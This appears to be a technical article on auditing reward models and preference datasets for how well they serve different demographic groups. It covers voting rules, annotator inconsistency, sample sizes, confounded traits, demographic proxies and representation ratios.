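Suppose 60% of annotators rank a prompt's three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

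| Response | Share preferring it to X | to Y | to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y ranks first, although 60% of annotators prefer X. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose Y over X, when only 40% do. Pooling here favours the minority, which would have hated X. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable responses and penalises divisive ones, and critics object that this favours bland answers.

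Many developers collect several annotators' choices for each comparison and train only on the majority choice. This ranks responses by a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many alternatives each response beats by a majority. X beats both Y and Z, so it ranks first, even though it is the last choice of 40% of annotators. A seemingly routine data-cleaning step can therefore decide which group the chatbot suits.

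The result also depends on the candidate responses. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. If the candidates included four near-identical versions of X, each version would average 54% and Y would average 52%, so X would win under the Borda count as well, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. If the information took one unit of benefit from each of 80 well-off students and gave 20 units to each of 20 poor students, it would do more good than harm, but 80% of the choices would still go against it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover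 average benefit from comparisons alone. An agreement rate has the same limitation, because it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

They also tested pooling on real data, with two sets of instructions in place of two groups. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons agreed with 72.6% of the helpfulness choices in a separate test set. One trained on both kinds agreed with 68.2%, and one trained only on harmlessness agreed with 49.5%, which is no better than chance. Pooling lowered agreement on helpfulness by 4.4 points, probably because the two aims sometimes conflict, although the combined model may also have learned each aim less well.

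### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators' choices and ratings show what they want at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently next time. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response: a non-attitude, where the annotator has no preference; a constructed preference, formed on the spot from whatever stands out; a measurement artifact, such as a misread scale; and a genuine preference.

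Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions are weak evidence about annotators in general. They also used the type of content to classify the cases, which made a greeting very likely to count as a non-attitude.

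In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The team judged three pairs of these prompts to be equivalent, but 17% of the time, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what would happen without the less consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

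The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. In a simulation with five randomly drawn annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The two counts together would be about 18.7%, which is close to the 18.6% figure.

The filter changes whose views count, whatever the exact figure. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings bias the data towards leniency, but their measure may also penalise a coherent point of view. Someone who considers most questions about privacy harmless and a few dangerous will give widely varying ratings within that theme. They will count as inconsistent even if they would repeat every rating next week, while someone who objects to the whole topic will count as consistent. A filter based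 on this measure could therefore remove annotators for being lenient.

Demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency among the 97 annotators in this part of the analysis, so the filter would probably not have removed any one demographic group. In another dataset, it could remove many members of a group with more lenient views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

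Other filters carry a similar risk. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days. They were often inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one response only "slightly better", so the paper tested models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the test cleaner, but if one group uses "much better" more freely than another, its choices will be overrepresented.

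Disagreement between people is also different from inconsistency within one person, and it often has nothing to do with carelessness. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Where annotators split between hate speech and offensive, 58% of the pairs who disagreed had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. With three labels per post and no information about the annotators, the study cannot show whether these differences were cultural or personal.

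Repeating questions may not reveal that annotators interpret them differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can answer consistently. If each reading is more common in a different group, an auditor will find a conflict loss that clearer instructions might have prevented.

Having to choose one response can also make people seem further apart than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One person may date it to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three responses and three raters per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority approval.

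That figure is less striking than it sounds, because the participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. The study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it doesn't show that the responses appealed to different cultural groups. The finding still matters for an audit, because misranking two responses does little harm if the person would have been happy with either, yet it lowers the agreement rate as much as ranking an insult above a good answer.

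### Estimating a ceiling from repeated labels

To estimate a group's ceiling, an auditor needs several members to judge the same comparisons. The simplest method is to find the share of members who chose the more popular option in each comparison, then average those shares. If five members split 4 to 1 on one pair and 3 to 2 on another, the shares are 80% and 60%, so the estimate is 70%. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) introduced the corresponding method for estimating a classifier's lowest possible error.

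The estimate is too high when there are few labels, because small samples look more united than the group is. With one label per comparison, it would always be 100%. The table shows the average estimate an auditor would get for two kinds of comparison.

| Actual split in the group | Actual ceiling | Estimate from 3 labels | From 5 labels | From 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
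| 50 to 50 | 50% | 75% | 69% | 59% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias shrinks quickly as labels are added when opinion is clearly one-sided, but slowly when it is evenly divided, where halving the bias takes about four times as many labels. This could distort an audit by group. If a minority group has fewer labels per comparison, its ceiling will be overestimated, and so will the reward model's shortfall from that ceiling.

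*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five raters judged each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, gives a ceiling of 0.741 on agreement with individual raters. This is the average share of raters who sided with the majority on each pair. Five raters choosing at random would average 0.69 by the same formula, so the true ceiling is probably well below 0.741.

One remedy is to use different people for the two steps. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each item into two halves, builds the ceiling from one half and scores against the other. For preferences, an auditor with five labels could take the majority of three people and check how often the other two agree with it. For an 80 to 20 split, they agree 74% of the time on average. This underestimates the ceiling because a majority of the three sometimes prefers the less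 popular response. Together, this figure and the simple estimate of 81% put the ceiling in a fairly narrow range.

If 73% of labels favor the warm response, everyone may lean slightly towards it, or 73% of people may always want it. Telling these apart requires the same people to judge the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. That is enough to estimate the average consistency of a large group, but too few repeats to justify excluding an individual. A person who makes the same choice 80% of the time could score 60% or 100% on 16 repeats.

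The auditor can use the ceilings to separate the two losses. For each comparison, the auditor estimates how each group splits between the responses, weights the groups by their shares of the training data and finds which response has the combined majority. A group's conflict loss is its ceiling minus its agreement with those majority choices. Its learning loss is its agreement with the majority choices minus its agreement with the actual model. Learning loss can be negative. In the example, a badly trained model that misranks some of the contested comparisons agrees with B more often than a perfect model would. For prompts with many candidate responses, the auditor would have to use the Borda ranking instead of the majority.

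The results also depend on how the auditor defines the groups. Suppose half of B's members are older and half are younger, and in one comparison all the older members choose response 1 and all the younger members choose response 2. B's ceiling for that comparison is 50%, and a model that scores response 1 higher reaches it, so B has no shortfall. If the auditor treats the older and younger members as separate groups, each group has a ceiling of 100%, and the younger group has a conflict loss of 100 points.

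## Which groups to compare and how many people each needs

An auditor who divides people by age may find a gap that disappears when the same people are divided by country. Speech recognition audits have this problem too, and they often contradict one another. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite some studies in which recognisers made more errors for women, some in which they made fewer, and others in which the answer depended on the subgroup. Results for older adults vary just as widely. The studies all agree only about children, for whom recognisers do worse.

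Herron and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to differences in method rather than to the studies' use of different recognisers, because most studies that tested several recognisers found that they did badly with the same groups.

### Separating traits that overlap

One speech recognition audit demonstrates the problem by testing three openly available recognisers on Fair-Speech, Meta's dataset of 593 American speakers. In a simple comparison, the error rate for men was about twice that for women, a much larger difference than other studies have found. The rate was higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, although voices hardly change in middle age. The recognisers did slightly worse than average on native English speakers, and they did better on several groups of non-native speakers than on native speakers.

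The men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be Black, so a gap between ethnic groups can look like a gap between men and women. To separate the two, Herron and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one recorded trait, such as men and women of the same age, ethnicity, first language and socio-economic background. The overall differences by age and gender disappeared, but there were still more errors for Black speakers and fewer for white speakers. Splitting the native English speakers by ethnicity also explained their odd result, because only the Black speakers among them had clearly more errors than other groups.

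Herron and colleagues' conclusion that gender and age have no broad effect on errors is probably too strong. Two genders, seven ethnic groups and three age bands would already make 42 combinations, with an average of 14 speakers in each, and comparing such small groups can easily miss a real difference. The groups' wording may also have differed. Ginjala and colleagues described the recordings as readings of shared sentences, but Herron and colleagues say that people spoke their commands rather than reading them. However, the share of words outside an English dictionary varied little between the larger groups.

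Preference data can cause the same confusion. Suppose a reward model agrees with British participants 70% of the time and with Indian participants 60% of the time, whatever their age. If 80% of the older participants are British and 80% of the younger ones are Indian, with the rest of each group from the other country, the agreement rate is 68% for older people and 62% for younger people. This 6-point gap comes from the mix of countries in each age group, and it would disappear if the auditor compared older and younger people within each country.

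Groups can also differ in the material they supply. Herron and colleagues advise auditors to check for differences in background noise and in the complexity of what people say. The nearest equivalent in preference data is the difficulty of the choices. If one group mostly chose between a good answer and a useless one, almost any reward model will agree with that group more often. Groups may also differ in how consistently they choose, which lowers the maximum agreement a model can reach with the less consistent group. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimated scores and consistency together from 42,306 comparisons in PRISM, and found that consistency varied substantially with people's demographic traits and context.

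Removing such differences is not always right. People of low socio-economic status in Fair-Speech were more likely to have noisy recordings. An audit that leaves those recordings out measures how well a recogniser handles these people's voices, but not how well it would work for them at home. Likewise, an auditor who gives everyone the same prompts will not find out whether the reward model does worse on the subjects that one group asks about most.

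An auditor cannot control for a trait that the dataset does not record. Herron and colleagues suggest comparing middle-aged groups, whose voices should be much alike, and treating a gap between them as a sign that they differ in some other way. This check doesn't work for preferences, because people of 35 and 50 may well want different things from a chatbot. An auditor could instead split people by something irrelevant, such as whether their participant number is odd or even. This split shows how large a gap chance can produce, but it cannot reveal an unrecorded trait.

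Comparing people by several traits at once can also reveal gaps that comparing them by one trait would miss. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch in which the difference between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. Comparing only the two regions would not have shown this variation with age.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, separated overlapping traits without splitting people into smaller and smaller groups. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with pairs of language models and choose the better one. Their statistical method gives each of the 28 models a general score, then adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Because it estimates all the adjustments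 together, it can distinguish a pattern linked to age from one linked to ethnicity or politics.

Age changed the rankings most. On average, a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. However, the method adds up the adjustments for each group, so it would miss a preference that only older Black participants share.

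An auditor who weights a combination of traits by its size in the target population needs to know that size. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by multiplying the shares of the single traits, and acknowledges that this assumes the traits are unrelated. If half of a population are women and 10% are over 80, this method gives 5%, but the true share of women over 80 is usually higher because women live longer.

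### Why more comparisons cannot replace more people

Herron and colleagues advise auditors to calculate each speaker's error rate and then average those rates. Otherwise, the people who spoke most dominate the result. Suppose one member of a ten-person group makes 300 comparisons, and the reward model agrees with 80% of them. The other nine make 20 comparisons each, and the model agrees with half. Pooling all the comparisons gives an agreement rate of 69%, while the average over people is 53%, which describes the group much better.

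The sample size is then the number of people. To detect a gap between two groups, an auditor needs n people in each, where

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the size of the gap, and σ is the standard deviation across people within a group. The two z values depend on the risk of error the auditor accepts. The usual choice is a 5% chance of reporting a gap that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which gives 1.96 and 0.84.

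Herron and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.10 in word error rate and a standard deviation of 0.15 between speakers. The formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 0.15² / 0.10², or about 35 speakers per group. They present this calculation for a test that looks for a gap in one direction only, but that test would need only about 28. The figure of 35 suits an auditor who doesn't know beforehand which group will do worse.

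Agreement gaps may well be smaller than that. With the same spread between people, detecting a gap of 4 points takes 2 × 2.80² × 0.15² / 0.04², or about 220 people per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Asking each person for more comparisons helps only up to a point, because it makes the estimate of each person's agreement rate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people. The table shows what detecting a 4-point gap requires if the average agreement rate is 65% and people's true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 15 points.

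| Comparisons per person | People needed per group | Comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 620 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 420 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 320 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 240 | 24,000 |
| Unlimited | 220 | – |

Increasing the comparisons per person from 10 to 100 reduces the number of people needed by less than half, so the total number of comparisons rises almost sixfold.

An auditor who treats every comparison as independent will be far too confident. If 50 people make 200 comparisons each, the auditor would calculate a standard error of about 0.5 points for the group's agreement rate, but the real one is about 2.2 points. Herron and colleagues criticise speech audits that claim statistical significance for groups of only a few speakers. Those auditors probably counted recordings rather than speakers.

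Few datasets have 220 people in every group, let alone in every combination of traits. Herron and colleagues therefore accept merging small groups into an "other" category, and merging age bands whose voices should be similar. Both are riskier when measuring preferences. People in an "other" category may want opposite things, and its agreement rate would then describe none of them. Merging age bands could hide differences between age groups, which were the largest differences in the study by Petrova and colleagues.

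Herron and colleagues also leave out speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the mean, because one unusual voice can distort the average of a small group. In a preference audit, the outliers may be the people the reward model serves worst, so an auditor who removes them should report the results with and without them.

### Chance differences among many groups

The more groups an auditor compares, the further apart the best and worst results will be by chance. Suppose eight groups have the same true agreement rate, and the auditor measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The highest and lowest results will differ by 5.7 points on average. The average difference would be 2.3 points with two groups and 7.5 with twenty. With standard errors that large, a gap of 6 points between the best-served and worst-served of eight groups is therefore no evidence of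 unequal treatment.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of group differences overstate them in this way, especially when some groups are small. They recommend the variance between groups, because the contribution of chance to it is easy to calculate:

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error.

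The auditor can estimate how much the groups' true agreement rates vary by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates. If the measured rates of eight groups have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, their variance is 6.25. A standard error of 2 points for each group accounts for 4 of that, which leaves 2.25, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

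Auditors often estimate how uncertain such a figure is by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from their data and recalculating the figure. Each new sample adds chance variation to what the data already contain, so Lum and colleagues apply a second correction for it. On a standard income dataset, differences between groups were significant with the uncorrected measures but not with the corrected one.

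Leaving out small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this further marginalises people who are already marginalised. An alternative is Petrova and colleagues' method, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also make a small group with unusual preferences look more typical than it is.

Extreme results for narrow combinations of traits need particular caution. In Fair-Speech, Whisper had its highest error rate for one such combination among Native Hawaiian speakers, although it made far fewer errors on Native Hawaiians as a whole than on Black speakers. Herron and colleagues note that such results can be statistically significant even with few speakers, which raises the risk of a wrong conclusion.

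### What a demographic label predicts

A large, carefully matched sample is of little use if the groups are unrelated to what people want. Several studies suggest that we can learn little about individuals from their demographic labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether each of 5,002 people would rate online comments as toxic. One version learned from each person's own ratings. A second also had a component for each demographic group, by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components, but with people shuffled between the groups at random. The version with real groups did not predict ratings significantly better than the version with shuffled groups.

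The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The labels could add little in this experiment because the models had already learned from each person's ratings. But in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers and others, training language models on people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings. Training on people's own ratings helped much more.

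The pattern is similar for chatbot responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) predicted how PRISM participants would rank responses. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's demographic traits and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that such tests measure the effect at the wrong level of aggregation. They asked language models to predict offensiveness ratings in three datasets, with and without the rater's demographic profile. The profile barely changed accuracy on individual ratings, which was 58.7% without it and 58.8% with it, averaged over offensive and inoffensive texts. Adding the profile reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.235 for the average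 rating within a group, and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average over all raters.

Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each rating into three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's demographic group differs from that, and how the individual rater differs from the group. Individual differences are so large that they hide the group difference. No single trait, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same text. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 points more often than pairs from different groups. Averaging over many raters in a group cancels most of the individual differences and makes the group difference visible.

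A reward model can agree with one group much more often than another even when group membership barely predicts individual preferences. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer the warm response to a prompt. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in people's choices. A reward model that scores the warm response higher agrees with 55% of A's choices and 45% of B's, a gap of 10 points. An audit by group measures this gap, so poor predictions for individuals are not a reason to abandon demographic comparisons.

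The largest improvement that Wang and colleagues report is weaker evidence than it seems. It is in predicting the average over all raters, where differences between groups mostly cancel, so it must come largely from a better estimate of what people in general think. In 37% of cases, the models without profiles predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object to a text, but this was true in only 17%. With profiles and instructions to reason about them, the models predicted this in 26% of cases. Mentioning a particular rater may just make the models predict more disagreement. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled groups, would show how much of the gain depends on the raters' actual traits.

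*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with the annotators of four content moderation datasets and found that the models consistently diverged from particular demographic groups. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) found that demographic labels improve predictions of hate speech ratings mainly when the people in the training data largely agree, the new texts are ambiguous, and the same groups appear in both. An auditor should therefore expect demographic gaps only on some kinds of prompt.

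### Measuring language, values and requests directly

A demographic label is often a proxy for something more specific. In speech recognition, dialect density explained why recognisers did well with the Black speakers from Rochester. An auditor of preferences might measure the language people write in, the values they state or the changes they ask for.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to describe a person in order to predict their ratings. A language model read some of the person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them, for example a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The past ratings themselves predicted best, followed by value profiles and then demographic traits. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party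 and ideology were highly predictive.

They also sorted people into a few clusters with similar values. Two such clusters predicted ratings of harmful chatbot conversations better than country did, and the clusters spanned all the demographic groups. On the political survey, the clusters were largely liberal or conservative, although the sorting method had no information about anyone's politics. Whether a demographic label is a good substitute for values thus depends on the subject.

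An auditor who clusters people by their ratings has to form the clusters from some comparisons and measure agreement on others, because groups formed from people's choices are bound to differ in those choices. Even then, a gap between people who tolerate swearing and people who do not doesn't show whether the reward model disadvantages women or Muslims. Sorensen and colleagues say that demographic data remain important for checking fairness.

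Stated values are easier to collect, but may be too general. PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity in a survey, but Chen and colleagues found that these ratings did not improve predictions of how people ranked responses. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in others. But adding such requests improved accuracy by only 0.13 points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole population.

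The small gain is partly due to a lack of data. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations randomly in two and estimated the person's tastes separately for each half. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. An auditor can't sort people reliably by tastes measured that poorly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try a language model trained on their own earlier choices. The participants liked it only marginally more than one trained on everyone's pooled choices.

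### When nobody recorded the groups

Many datasets lack the demographic information needed for an audit by group. Herron and colleagues note that several prominent speech datasets record too few demographic traits or label them unreliably, and that some countries restrict the analysis of ethnic minorities. An auditor might then infer people's groups from their names, addresses or writing.

Errors in inferring people's groups can hide a gap, especially for small groups. Suppose the true gap is 10 points, and the auditor assigns 80% of the people in each group correctly. If the groups are equally large, the measured gap is 6 points. If the minority makes up 10% of the sample, more than two-thirds of the people assigned to it belong to the majority, and the measured gap falls to 2.8 points. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) points out that, in practice, inference is often even less accurate for the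 smallest groups.

Inferring who belongs to a group can also overstate a gap. If an auditor identifies Black users by dialect features in their prompts, the inferred group will consist mainly of people with high dialect density. A reward model that handles the dialect badly would show a larger gap with this group than with Black users in general. When auditors have to infer groups, *De-Biasing the Bias* recommends calculating how the result would change under different assumptions about the inference's accuracy. Asking a random sample of users which group they belong to would show which assumptions are realistic.

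Inferring someone's group can also harm them by exposing a religion or sexual orientation they chose not to disclose, or by assigning them to a group they do not identify with. Sorensen and colleagues see a similar danger in value profiles, which are guesses about beliefs that people may want to keep private. Kirk and colleagues found that their participants preferred chatbots to be personalised by asking people what they want, rather than by inferring it from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. An auditor who asks directly, explains the purpose and lets people decline will probably get better data, although those who decline may differ from those who answer.

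Some methods need no demographic labels. Herron and colleagues mention speech research that finds clusters of speakers with high error rates and then looks at what they have in common. An auditor of a reward model could likewise look for clusters of prompts or people with low agreement rates, then test the same clusters on new comparisons to rule out chance. This can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, but without demographic data the auditor cannot tell which groups it affects most.

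## Who and what is missing from preference data

An agreement rate covers only the people, prompts and responses in the test data, however carefully an auditor chooses the groups. A dataset can underrepresent a group in three ways: few of its members may have been annotators, few prompts may be in their language or about their concerns, or none of the candidate responses may be what they want. Auditors need a separate measure for each gap, and hiring more annotators from the group does not close all three.

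### Counting people and counting comparisons

The simplest measure of missing annotators is a representation ratio:

representation ratio = the group's share of the data / the group's share of the target population.

Dividing a group's share of the data by its share of the target population gives a ratio of 1 if the group has its proportionate share and 0.5 if it has half of that. An auditor can count the data by people or by comparisons, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the target population and supplies 30 of the 200 annotators. Those 30 make 20 comparisons each, while the other 170 make about 55 each. The group's ratio is then 0.75 when counted by people and about 0.3 when counted by comparisons.

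| | From the group | From everyone else | Group's share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 30 | 170 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Comparisons | 600 | 9,400 | 6% | 0.30 |

Training adds up the penalty over all comparisons, so the ratio of 0.30 describes the group's influence on the reward model's scores. The ratio of 0.75 describes how many of its members took part. An auditor needs both because a group's comparisons can be numerous but all come from a few people.

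A developer can correct the ratio by comparisons after collecting the data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) divides the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator made, so that every annotator counts equally. In the example, this raises the group's share from 6% to 15%, and giving its members about 1.4 times as much weight as the others would raise it to 20%. But the data on the group's preferences would still come from only 30 people. If they are not typical of the group, the extra weight magnifies the error.

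### Who annotated the open datasets

The early datasets came from very few people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their alignment data, reports that all the annotators lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Even a random sample of 28 people from the public would still have about a one in four chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

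For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and did not release their comparisons. About half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, which can remove people with unusual views even from a demographically balanced pool.

Most group-level audits of reward models rely on PRISM because it records who made each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific in late 2023 to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then each held about six conversations with language models from a pool of 21. In each conversation, they rated up to four responses to their opening prompt on a sliding scale and continued with the highest-rated model. Auditors turn these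 ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one. Sana and colleagues obtained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people this way.

PRISM is broad, but it does not represent the world. Two samples of 300 people each, matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, make up 40% of the participants. The two countries have about 5% of the world's population, so their representation ratio would be about 8 for a global target population. For the other countries, the researchers set quotas to recruit similar numbers from each world region. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

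The British and American samples also diverged from the census during data collection. The researchers partly corrected this by creating balanced subsets, which contain 473 people. Balancing more traits shrinks the sample further. Sana and colleagues tried to draw a panel from PRISM that matched American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and marital status. The largest panel that met their quotas had 145 members, only 56 of whom were from the American part of the study.

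PRISM has other limits as a basis for audits. Each prompt has only one annotator, so an auditor cannot estimate a group's ceiling from repeated labels. The responses come from 2023 models instructed to write no more than 50 words, and people may judge current chatbots' longer answers differently. The follow-up by Kirk and colleagues added about 8,500 conversations, but its participants came from 52 countries, compared with PRISM's 75, and all the models they tried were versions of Meta's Llama.

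An experiment with the PRISM ratings suggests that the make-up of the rater pool affects how well the chosen model suits different groups. Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, chose the language model each sample rated highest on average, and checked how everyone else had rated it. When the sample was all men, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less. When it was all white Americans, the population as a whole did at least as well as with a representative sample, but non-white Americans did worse.

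### What laboratories disclose

People outside a company need to know who its annotators are to calculate a representation ratio. Chalkidis read the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Only the papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 describe the annotators' backgrounds. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference comparisons. Chalkidis found nothing about how Alibaba selected annotators for its Qwen models.

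*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or undisclosed choice of respondents can bias the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they publish, reports that in 2023 all the companies it covered were opaque about the human labour behind their data. Disclosure on this point improved in 2024, when several companies explained that they used no human labour to create training data.

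Chalkidis's survey ends in September 2025, so it does not cover the models now in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card lists crowd workers' tasks, but the list is not enough to calculate a ratio.

### Prompts in other languages and on other subjects

The representation ratio can also be computed for the language of prompts. None of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 1% of those in PRISM are in a language other than English. If 40% of a chatbot's users write in other languages, PRISM's ratio for them is 0.01 / 0.40, or 0.025. Counting languages misses dialects, since a dataset can be entirely in English and contain hardly any AAL.

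Topics are harder to count than languages. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the prompts. For each topic, they divided each group's share of the prompts by its share of the participants. If women were half of the participants but wrote 60% of the prompts on a topic, the result would be 1.2.

They also tested which traits predicted the choice of topic, holding the other traits constant. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people wrote more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

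These differences are modest. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. Removing one group from PRISM would therefore probably change how often some topics come up, but would eliminate few topics altogether. This might not hold for people who speak no English. The instructions also influenced the topics, because participants had to devote two-thirds of their conversations to their values or to something controversial.

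Comparisons within the dataset cannot reveal subjects that nobody raised. To find those, an auditor needs a separate sample of what the group asks chatbots in daily life. If questions about housing benefits make up 6% of that sample and 0.5% of the dataset's prompts, the ratio of the dataset share to the sample share is about 0.08.

The people who write the prompts may also differ from the people who judge the responses. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, but the contractors judged the responses. An auditor would need a separate ratio for each group.

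### Responses that nobody was offered

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If the model generates only secular replies for annotators to compare, those who want a religious reply can't express that preference.

Candidate coverage measures this gap. It is the share of prompts for which at least one candidate expresses what the group would choose. If religious annotators would want a reply that mentions faith for 50 prompts, and the candidates include such a reply for 10 of them, coverage for those prompts is 20%. To calculate it, the auditor must first learn what people would choose if they had the option.

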